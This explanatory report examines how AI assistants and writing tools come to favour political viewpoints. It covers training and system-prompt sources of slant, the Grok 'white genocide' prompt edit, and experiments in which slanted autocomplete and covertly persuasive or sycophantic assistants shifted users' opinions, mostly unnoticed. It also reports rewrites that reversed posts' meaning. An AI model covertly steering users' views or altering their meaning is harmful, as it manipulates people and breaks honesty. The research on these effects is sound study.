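# Governing the viewpoints built into AI assistants and writing tools: disclosure, auditing and choice

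## How an assistant comes to favour a viewpoint, and who decides

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The same kind of model powers writing tools, which are features that suggest, draft, rewrite, summarise or explain the text people exchange on social networks and elsewhere. On questions that divide the public, such as abortion or gun control, these systems often lean measurably towards one side. This lean is called viewpoint slant, whatever its cause.

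An assistant's viewpoint can reach people who never asked for an opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who drafts a post reading "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students" and clicks a button marked "Improve my post". The tool drops the "might", opens with "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning" and promises a revolution for every student. The example is invented, but LinkedIn ran a real post-improving feature for more than two years. In the study, nine language models rewrote human posts under an explicit instruction to preserve voice and meaning, and the rewrites still moved opinions in consistent directions on most topics.

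Either the developer or the operator could cause such a shift. The developer trains the underlying model. The operator offers the assistant or writing tool to users and sets its instructions. One company may fill both roles, or a social network may add a button that runs another firm's model.

### Where a viewpoint can enter

There are five points of entry between the training data and the screen. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

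| Layer | Who controls it | Can the user see it? | How fast can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, who selects it, and everyone who fills the web with text | Rarely; a few open models publish theirs | Months, since it takes a new training run |
| Post-training | The developer, through its raters and written guidelines | Mostly not, though some developers publish their guidelines | Days to weeks |
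| System prompt | The operator | Normally not, unless the operator publishes it | Minutes |
| Retrieved sources | The operator | In part: citations show what the system used, never what it skipped | Minutes to hours |
| Interface (autocomplete, rewrite, explain) | The operator | The button, yes; the instructions behind it, no | Hours to days |

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across huge collections of documents, mostly from the web. The patterns it learns, including political ones, are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training sets of three open model families. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side, but left-leaning documents outnumbered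 right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The researchers also compared the models' answers to 239 policy statements with the documents' stances on eight policy issues, and found an average correlation of 0.88. However, eight issues make a small sample, the result for one of the three families was not statistically significant, and a correlation cannot show that changing the text would change the model. The labelling probably did not create the imbalance between left- and right-leaning documents, since the classifier used to label them missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

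Developers choose training text from the web but do not write it, and governments benefit from this, perhaps knowingly. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Developers can filter their training text to counter this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter that removes Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the alternatives and leaves a single state-endorsed view on some topics.

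A model straight out of pre-training makes a poor assistant. It continues text, and may not know when to stop. Post-training is the later stage that shapes how it behaves and answers. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and the developer tunes the main model to earn high scores. In its idealised form the result follows a simple rule:

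new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how heavily the reward counts. If two answers earn the same reward, tuning doesn't change how likely the model is to give one relative to the other. So a lean the model picked up from its training text remains unless answers that show it are rated lower.

A reward model can inherit bias from the model it is built on, as well as from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, each built on either a Llama or a Gemma model. The same developer had trained two of them, one from each family, on the same human preferences. When they scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model ranked variants of "Freedom"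 highest. These answers are not partisan positions, but the result means that a developer could recruit a perfectly balanced panel of raters and still end up with different values depending on the model it started from.

Researchers have not settled whether post-training adds to a model's political slant. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found base models (those without post-training) close to zero on its bias measure and their tuned versions clearly further left. Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already leaned left. They also found that post-training data contained less politics than pre-training data but was more lopsided, with up to about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that the two findings might both hold, because base models often give rambling or off-topic answers, which can hide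 a lean they already have. It also suggests that raters could amplify a lean without anyone intending it, since they bring the norms of their culture and some may mark answers according to what they think their employer wants.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator to the model, which users normally do not see. It is short and easy to edit, and it has a surprisingly strong effect on the model's answers. *Position is Power* (2025) compared the effect of placing the same information in the user's message and in the system prompt. When asked to describe heterosexual people, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a secular answer if the user wrote "I am a Christian", but brought in God's design for human relationships if the system prompt stated that the user was a Christian. In their rewriting test, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a range of ideological viewpoints to the start of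 the system prompt. The models' tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

Many assistants also search for sources and write their answers from what they find, so a rule about which sources to skip can change the answer without changing the model. For example, in February 2025 a change to the instructions for Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made it ignore certain sources. This censored criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

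The interface matters because a model's lean varies with the task. In the rewriting study, models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction in which they pushed other people's posts. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but edited posts against it. A company that tests its model only by asking it about politics therefore doesn't know how a "rewrite" button using that model will affect the views in users' posts. The instructions behind a feature can matter too. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced an abortion-related bias in X's "Explain this post" to a single guideline.

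Users also influence the viewpoint an assistant favours, in ways no company fully controls. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models may adapt their political stance to signals in a user's wording and assumptions, so two people could get different slants from the same product.

### Steering, slant and error

Viewpoint steering occurs when a developer or operator deliberately makes a system favour one side. Slant is broader and includes leans that nobody chose. Slant from lopsided web text in the training data may look the same to a user as slant from a line in the system prompt, and telling them apart usually requires access to the prompts, the data or the record of who changed what.

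Factual error is a separate matter from bias. If an assistant invents a court case, a reader can look it up. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Means Left* that checking facts will catch an invention but not a bias. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists ways to mislead using only true statements: leaving out a key fact, picking convenient examples, or casting doubt on only one side's sources. He also warns against inferring slant just because a user changes their mind after talking to an assistant, since one side may have had the better argument.

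It is not always clear what counts as steering. The TildeOpen filter fits the definition because it deliberately makes one government's positions rarer in the training text. But its purpose is to offset a slant that censorship had already put into the source. Someone who objects to all steering has to say whether leaving the propaganda in would have been neutral.

### Grok in May 2025

There was little doubt about the source of the slant in one case involving Grok, which xAI both develops and operates on X, Musk's social network. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had often promoted, in answers to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer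 scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. She told the Associated Press that chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's made nearly identical points whatever the question, and she concluded that someone had hard-coded them (Newsday, 2025).

By Thursday the answers had stopped and xAI had deleted them. Late that day, nearly two days after the change, the company issued a statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes at length. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against its policies and values. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and keep a 24-hour monitoring team.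 It did not identify the employee responsible, and when CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* was published, it had not said whether that person still worked there. Outsiders had only xAI's account of who made the change and why.

The promised measures did not prevent another incident. In July 2025, xAI removed another directive from Grok's prompt after the chatbot had produced antisemitic posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison then noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the July posts appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, which weakens the case for prompt publication as a remedy.

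The May edit needed no retraining and took effect within hours. Golbeck thought a mistake had made the answer come up far more often than its author intended, which exposed the edit. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

### Why there is no neutral version to go back to

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed to treat undisclosed ideological steering as a possible deception of consumers. This prompted organised opposition to the idea that companies could simply remove the steering and hand over the model underneath. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that a model has no natural state for developers to spoil. On its account, a raw model reflects a blend of conflicting texts, and engineers must build in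 any accuracy or balance it later shows. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) likewise argue that no one can finish post-training without choosing which answers to prefer. Quoting the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, they add that even a representative panel of raters would tend to reproduce the norms of its society at that moment.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue on philosophical grounds that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is itself a position. Saying nothing is not neutral either, because inaction tends to favour the stronger side.

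These arguments defeat the idea that a model has a factory setting, but they do less to refute the idea of steering. People could see what happened to Grok on 14 May by comparing its answers before and after the edit, without needing a perfectly neutral version. ZwillGen describes a model as "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down", which fails to distinguish teaching a model to answer questions from telling it which side to take. A rule could in principle apply only to the second.

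Fisher and colleagues also keep neutrality as an aim. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they argue that it can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. An assistant that refuses political questions is safe and easy to understand, but it withholds information people may need. One that sets out every reasonable view has to decide which views are reasonable, and may make a weak claim seem as credible as a strong one. Stray proposes a test that could settle some of this by survey. People on each side would be asked whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the assistant would give the answer with the highest approval rate that is equal across all sides. He concedes that this rate might be only 20% for the war in Gaza. Someone must also decide which sides to include, and whether people who believe the Earth is flat are one of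 them.

Developers already work towards approximate targets. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and bases its test for political bias on the specification's standards of objectivity. When Anthropic ran its own even-handedness test in November 2025, scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). A competitor's test is not conclusive, but a spread that wide suggests that systems are not all equally biased and that developers can reduce bias. The Hoover Institution reports that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived in models' answers.

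### The policy question

For now the choice of target rests with the companies. *AI's Political Architecture* observes that, without shared standards, technology executives are "effectively left to decide the ideological direction of these models". The FTC (2026) proposal would leave them that choice but threaten action if they hide it. Whether the law should compel disclosure, and of what, is the central question, and it competes with several other answers:

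- A disclosure duty would make developers and operators tell users when they have deliberately steered a system towards one side.
- Independent auditors could test systems for slant and publish the results, whether or not anyone intended the slant.
- Governments could set the rules themselves, by requiring neutrality or by prescribing or forbidding particular views.
- Writing tools could carry duties of their own, such as showing users where a rewrite has changed their meaning.
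- Or the state could leave slant alone and rely on a market in which people choose among assistants with different, openly stated politics.

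## What slanted suggestions do to the person writing

A slanted writing tool can influence its user before anyone else reads the text. By 2023 researchers knew that biased suggestions could slant a film or restaurant review. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked whether such suggestions could also change what people think about a public issue.

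The researchers recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed them a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. Each participant wrote a reply of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an autocomplete tool running on OpenAI's GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. About a second and a half after a writer paused, a suggested continuation appeared in grey, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. In early trials, the suggestions drifted towards the writer's side whenever the writer argued firmly against the tool's assigned view. The researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to return the suggestions to the assigned view.

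A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinions in the finished posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People whose tool praised or criticised social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the same view as their tool.

Haste explains some of this shift. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the tool's side, but those who took four to six minutes still moved about half as far. Most participants did not leave the writing to the tool. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions.

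In a survey afterwards, 35% of the unaided writers said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose tool suggested praise for it. That tool moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), and the critical tool moved them by 0.19. The effect on the posts was about 0.5, more than twice the effect on opinions. The team did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating a view can commit people to it. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the experiment cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

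Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with their tool said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the tool had affected their argument.

### Five more topics

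One topic and one survey question provide little evidence on which to base policy. In March 2026, *Science Advances* published a larger test, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data.

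In the first experiment described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which was set to favour the tests and offered phrases of about 24 words. The writers with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than the unaided group on a five-point scale. The scale ran from 1 (no) through 3 (not sure) to 5 (yes), according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the shift was about an eighth of its length.

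A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The list moved opinions less than the autocomplete did. Both groups saw arguments for the same side, so new information cannot fully explain the autocomplete's effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the slanted views into their own text.

In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the main weakness of the 2023 design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person moved. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The tool, now running on GPT-4, made conservative or liberal suggestions depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", it continued the sentence by saying that the death penalty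 should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the tool moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. As in 2023, most people missed the slant. About three-quarters of those who had the tool called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who had the tool accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. This group selected itself, so comparing it with the unaided writers is less reliable than comparing whole groups. But the selection probably biased the result against finding a shift. In the 2023 data, people who disagreed with the tool accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who refused every suggestion were already more opposed to standardised tests than average, and their answers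 should have been further from the tool's position than those of the unaided writers.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how a suggestion could change the mind of someone who rejects it. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated autocomplete tool. Straight afterwards, they interviewed each writer over a replay of the session, pausing at particular suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. They used the answers to build a three-stage model of the process.

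First, the suggestions captured writers' attention. In classic accounts of writing, people begin by searching their memory for things to say, and the tool offered its text during the pauses when participants were doing this. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Reading and judging a ready-made sentence also took less effort than composing one, so writers went from asking themselves what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the suggestion.

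Participants then chose suggestions by whether they agreed with them, and many accepted any that did not contradict their views. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Polished prose also persuaded some, who took it as a sign of expertise. Two came to trust the tool enough to press tab before they had finished reading the suggested sentence.

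In the last stage, writers adapted the suggestion. They shortened it, swapped in words they would normally use, or added a story from their own lives, but usually kept its framing. Even people who rejected a suggestion often stayed on its subject to argue with it. Participants said they felt in control throughout because they could delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the tool suggested.

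Bhat and colleagues checked this account against more data by reanalysing 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with a tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, which fits the idea that they spent much of the time judging suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the post by 3.97. It multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in text people typed themselves by 1.65.

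Some of that link could arise because the writing shapes the suggestions. An autocomplete tool continues what the writer has begun, so a person already writing about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical tool still devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did.

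This helps to explain the results for people who accepted nothing, since a rejected suggestion can still set the subject, but it doesn't explain why their opinions changed afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci, lead author on the 2026 experiments, gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer what they think from what they wrote (self-perception). Or the arguments for one side may be fresher in their memory when they take the survey (biased scanning). Biased scanning most easily explains the change in people who accepted nothing, because it requires only that they saw the suggestions. Williams-Ceci said the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the three.

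If the trouble starts when suggestions interrupt a writer's own search for ideas, it might help to write down one's own thoughts before turning to AI. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, a co-author of all three studies, told Science News that he does this.

### The warning that did not work

The second experiment of 2026 also tested the most obvious remedy, telling participants about the tool's bias. One group received a warning before writing, and another received a debriefing immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift in their attitudes. The researchers had expected the warning to work, since similar messages have had some success against misinformation.

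Accounts of the warning's wording differ. Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team had urged people to be careful because "the AI is going to be (or was) biased". The magazine's own summary says the warning was about misinformation, while Science News calls it similar to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The difference matters for policy because a notice about mistakes prompts people to look for factual errors, not for slant, and a disclosure law would require something much closer to a notice about bias.

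A null result also does not prove that warnings have no effect. The team divided 1,097 people among four topics and at least four groups (unaided, unwarned, warned beforehand and debriefed afterwards), so each group had fewer than 280 people on average. With groups of that size, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

The result is still surprising, because warnings about chatbots have worked. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with a model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short notice explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice cut the change in opinion by 48%. In the second of two studies, some participants also read which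 way the model would argue, and this made no detectable difference. So if the warning on the writing tool failed because it was too vague, naming the direction of the slant might not have helped.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Each of its 2,144 participants held a popular belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it. Telling participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%.

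Notices that only identify text as AI-generated have done much worse. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policy shifted readers' views by almost ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between readers who saw an AI label, a human label or no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot with the kind of label used in the European Union. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade did reduce its influence.

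Two results don't fit the idea that a notice works when it reveals a motive and fails when it reveals only a machine. One is from the autocomplete experiment. The other is from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which kept a banner above the chat window throughout conversations with a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters its user and agrees too readily. Explicit warnings about sycophancy made the 2,610 participants think the assistant less objective, but had little effect on how far it swayed them.

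This may be because people can resist an argument more easily when they recognise it as someone else's. In the transcripts collected by DiGiuseppe and Robison, participants who had received the strongest bias message wrote more and argued back more, which supports this explanation. Autocomplete gives participants no opponent to argue with, and by the time they take the survey, they have written or approved the sentence themselves. A flattering assistant mostly tells people what they already believe, so they may see nothing to resist. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their topics, their wording and how they measured influence. Adding Orchinik and Rand's notice to an autocomplete tool would test it directly.

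### What this means for disclosure

The failed warning weakens one argument for disclosure, that people who know about a slant can correct for it. The best available evidence on writing tools is that people don't. A note about bias beneath a "rewrite" button may therefore not protect the people who click it.

There are still other arguments for disclosure. The participants had to use the tool they were given, but a customer who learns of a slant before signing up can choose a different one. There is some evidence that people would act on this knowledge. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, those who read the strongest bias message were less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions. Even if disclosure doesn't change how people read suggestions, auditors can compare an operator's public statement of how it steered its tool with the tool's output, and a regulator can challenge the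 statement if it proves false.

A warning that makes people resist slanted advice may also make them resist good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT defended the consensus of economists and had instructions to stay truthful. Without a warning, 34% of participants fully reversed their mistaken belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether help has to arrive at the same time as the suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an early attempt at this, an interface that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's. People who tried it used the display to decide when to rephrase and how much they wanted the AI to shape their text. This doesn't establish whether the display also protects their opinions.

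### How far the evidence reaches

All these autocomplete experiments used tools deliberately built to be heavily one-sided. In a 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the tool suggested supported the side it had been told to take. Few commercial tools are likely to be so consistent, and some may make writing more neutral instead of pushing it to one side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for instance, heavy use of a model raised the share of essays that took neither side by 69%. The autocomplete results are therefore better evidence about deliberate steering than about accidental slant.

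The participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake. Someone posting under their own name might be more careful with their words, though how much more is unclear. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked British adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own views, and they changed only 23% of the paragraphs.

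The independence of these studies is also a concern. Four of the six researchers behind the 2026 experiments had worked on the 2023 one, and three of those researchers also worked on *Reactive Writers*, which reuses the 2023 data. A replication by an unconnected team would be very useful. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reviews studies of a related question, whether stereotypes pass from a model to the people writing with it, and their results are mixed. One study of German-language peer reviews found no transfer, probably because the assistant's suggestions were not biased. In another, people kept writing stereotyped stories even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. So writers don't simply absorb whatever a tool offers, and a tool designed to correct a prejudice may have less effect than its makers hope.

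The largest gap in the evidence is how long the effect lasts. The autocomplete experiments measured opinions in the same session as the writing, and the 2023 paper describes the shift as "likely transient". Chatbot studies give a rough idea of what to expect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study, found that changes in moral judgement were still there after two weeks. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation and found that its effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

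Repeated exposure might offset this fading. Jakesch and colleagues argued that their experiment could understate the danger, because participants used the tool once while real users would meet the same slant day after day. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

The best test of repeated exposure so far, which used a chatbot, gives less cause for alarm. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters an assistant to use in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the same subject moved other participants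 by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect building up, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it, though nobody had told them about the steering.

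An autocomplete tool might be more or less persuasive than the covert chatbot, which had to slip a few sentences into conversations about something else. Autocomplete offers suggestions while someone is already writing an opinion, and can do so at every pause, so each use may be closer to the open conversation. But it can influence political views only when people use it to write about politics, which many may seldom do.

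Velez and colleagues also ran a side test on social media, the subject of the 2023 experiment. They paid participants to discuss it with an assistant that was either favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, not far from the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found with autocomplete, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If writing tools behave similarly, one session with a slanted tool produces a small change of opinion that lasts for weeks and then mostly fades, though the post written with it can stay online for years.

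## How small rewrites add up across a social network

People who read posts written with a slanted tool may shift their views slightly and then run their own posts through the same tool. If the tool pushes every post in the same direction, many small edits might move public opinion further than any single edit could. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this possibility with experiments on language models, a mathematical model of a social network, and an audit of a feature on X.

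### What the models did to people's posts

The researchers asked nine language models to improve people's Twitter (now X) posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. They also asked the models to turn one-sentence arguments from the web into posts on eight topics, including gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy. The two tasks covered 13 topics, with abortion in both. The models came from five families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. In a system prompt, the researchers told each model to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Each model rewrote each text 15 times, five for each of three wordings of the request, such as "Make the following post more engaging".

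The researchers scored the opinions in these texts with five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, they averaged the numbers for texts that people had labelled as in favour, and separately for those labelled as against. A new text then got a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), depending on which average it resembled more. This method put 87% of the human-written posts on the correct side, but only 82% of those about feminism. One feminist wrote wryly that trying to make the world better apparently made them ugly, and the post scored 0.70. Llama's version called the author "unapologetically beautiful" and scored 0.97.

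The score reflects how confident the classifiers are about which side a text is on, not how strongly the text argues for that side. Clearer writing alone could push scores towards 0 and 1, raising them for supporting posts and lowering them for opposing ones. In a balanced sample, the two effects would roughly cancel out, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that average scores moved one way. Gemma 3 12B, the model they used for their simulations, raised scores on five of the six topics in the improvement task and lowered them only on atheism.

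The five topics include both Clinton and Trump, so the lean is not simply a preference for one party. Some of it may come from a general drift towards upbeat language, which makes a post about almost anyone sound more supportive. The models were more consistent on policy questions. They tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to oppose the death penalty, according to the same team's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

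The main results leave out every rewrite that took the opposite side from the original, because the researchers assumed a user would refuse to publish it. They counted these reversals separately. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed sides for Gemma 3 12B, which had some of the highest rates, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had some of the lowest. The gun control and death penalty figures come from the drafting task and the others from the improvement task.

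| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Larger models did not always do better. The larger versions of Llama and Gemma reversed fewer posts opposing feminism than the smaller versions did, but the larger version of Qwen reversed more (36%, compared with 30% for the smaller version).

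Many reversals look like misread sarcasm. One person mocked alarm about summer ice melting and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral treated the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction". If opponents of a cause mock it more often than supporters do, a tool that misses sarcasm will favour the cause even if it has no political bias. But sarcasm can't explain every case. Llama turned a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one that ended with "#ProChoice".

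A writer would probably catch a reversal like that, but smaller shifts are easier to miss. In the British experiment described earlier, people left most AI-written paragraphs unedited. Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human users, so they could not measure which edits people would accept. They also had no human readers to check the scores, and AI-written posts might confuse classifiers trained on human writing. However, the scores changed as expected when the researchers told Gemma to support liberal or conservative views, with its edits scoring as more favourable to Clinton or to Trump respectively.

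The correlation of 0.41 between models' stated opinions and their edits, mentioned earlier, means that the opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias. The researchers measured the opinions by having each model complete a statement on each topic containing the words "I believe that". The example posts suggest why models that spoke favourably of atheism edited posts against it. One post was a mock proof that God is impossible, tagged "#logic". Llama's "improved" version suggested that limits on miracles limit God's power and carried the tag "#faith". The models seem to have turned mockery of religion into something uplifting, and uplifting posts about God are scored as opposing atheism. GPT-5.6 Luna may be an exception, since it reversed slightly more posts in favour of atheism than against it.

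### How a shift spreads

The network model extends one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people mix their starting opinion with the opinions their contacts express:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of contacts' expressed opinions

The parameter λ (lambda) measures stubbornness. At λ = 0.3, people give 30% of the weight to their starting opinion and 70% to their contacts' opinions, and some contacts may count more than others.

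Tsirtsis and colleagues added a writing tool that sits between people. When someone holds opinion x, their contacts see an edited version of it:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν (nu) is the opinion towards which the tool pulls every post, and m, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that survives. For example, with m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, the tool closes a fifth of the gap, moving a post from 0.45 to 0.50. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra contact who never changes their mind, which the researchers call an "invisible neighbor".

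If everyone used the tool once and nobody influenced anyone else, the average expressed opinion would move by the one-off bias:

one-off bias = (1 − m)(ν − average starting opinion)

For a population with an average starting opinion of 0.45, this is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Social influence then repeats the edit. In the first round, people with λ = 0.3 give 70% of the weight to edited posts, so the average opinion rises from 0.45 to 0.485. They write their next posts from this new position and the tool edits those too, which takes the average to 0.505 and then to 0.516. Each rise is 56% of the one before (0.8 × 0.7), so the rises shrink and the average settles. Adding them all up gives the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

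amplification factor = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In this example the factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, so the tool's shift of 0.05 in the average post leads to a final shift of about 0.08. A population that began slightly against the proposal, at 0.45, ends up slightly in favour, at 0.53.

The formula is exact only if everyone is equally stubborn and uses the tool for every post, and the tool pulls in the straight-line way described above. Influence must also balance, so that each person has as much total influence on others as others have on them. Networks of friends who influence each other equally meet this condition, but a network where a few celebrities have millions of followers doesn't. If influence is unbalanced or some people are more stubborn than others, the researchers can still calculate each person's shift, but it depends on who influences whom.

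Even when the conditions hold, the tool's bias does not always grow. The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible once people give at least half the weight to their starting opinion. Keeping the tool and the population from the example and changing only the stubbornness gives these results:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Final shift | Final average opinion |
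|---|---|---|---|
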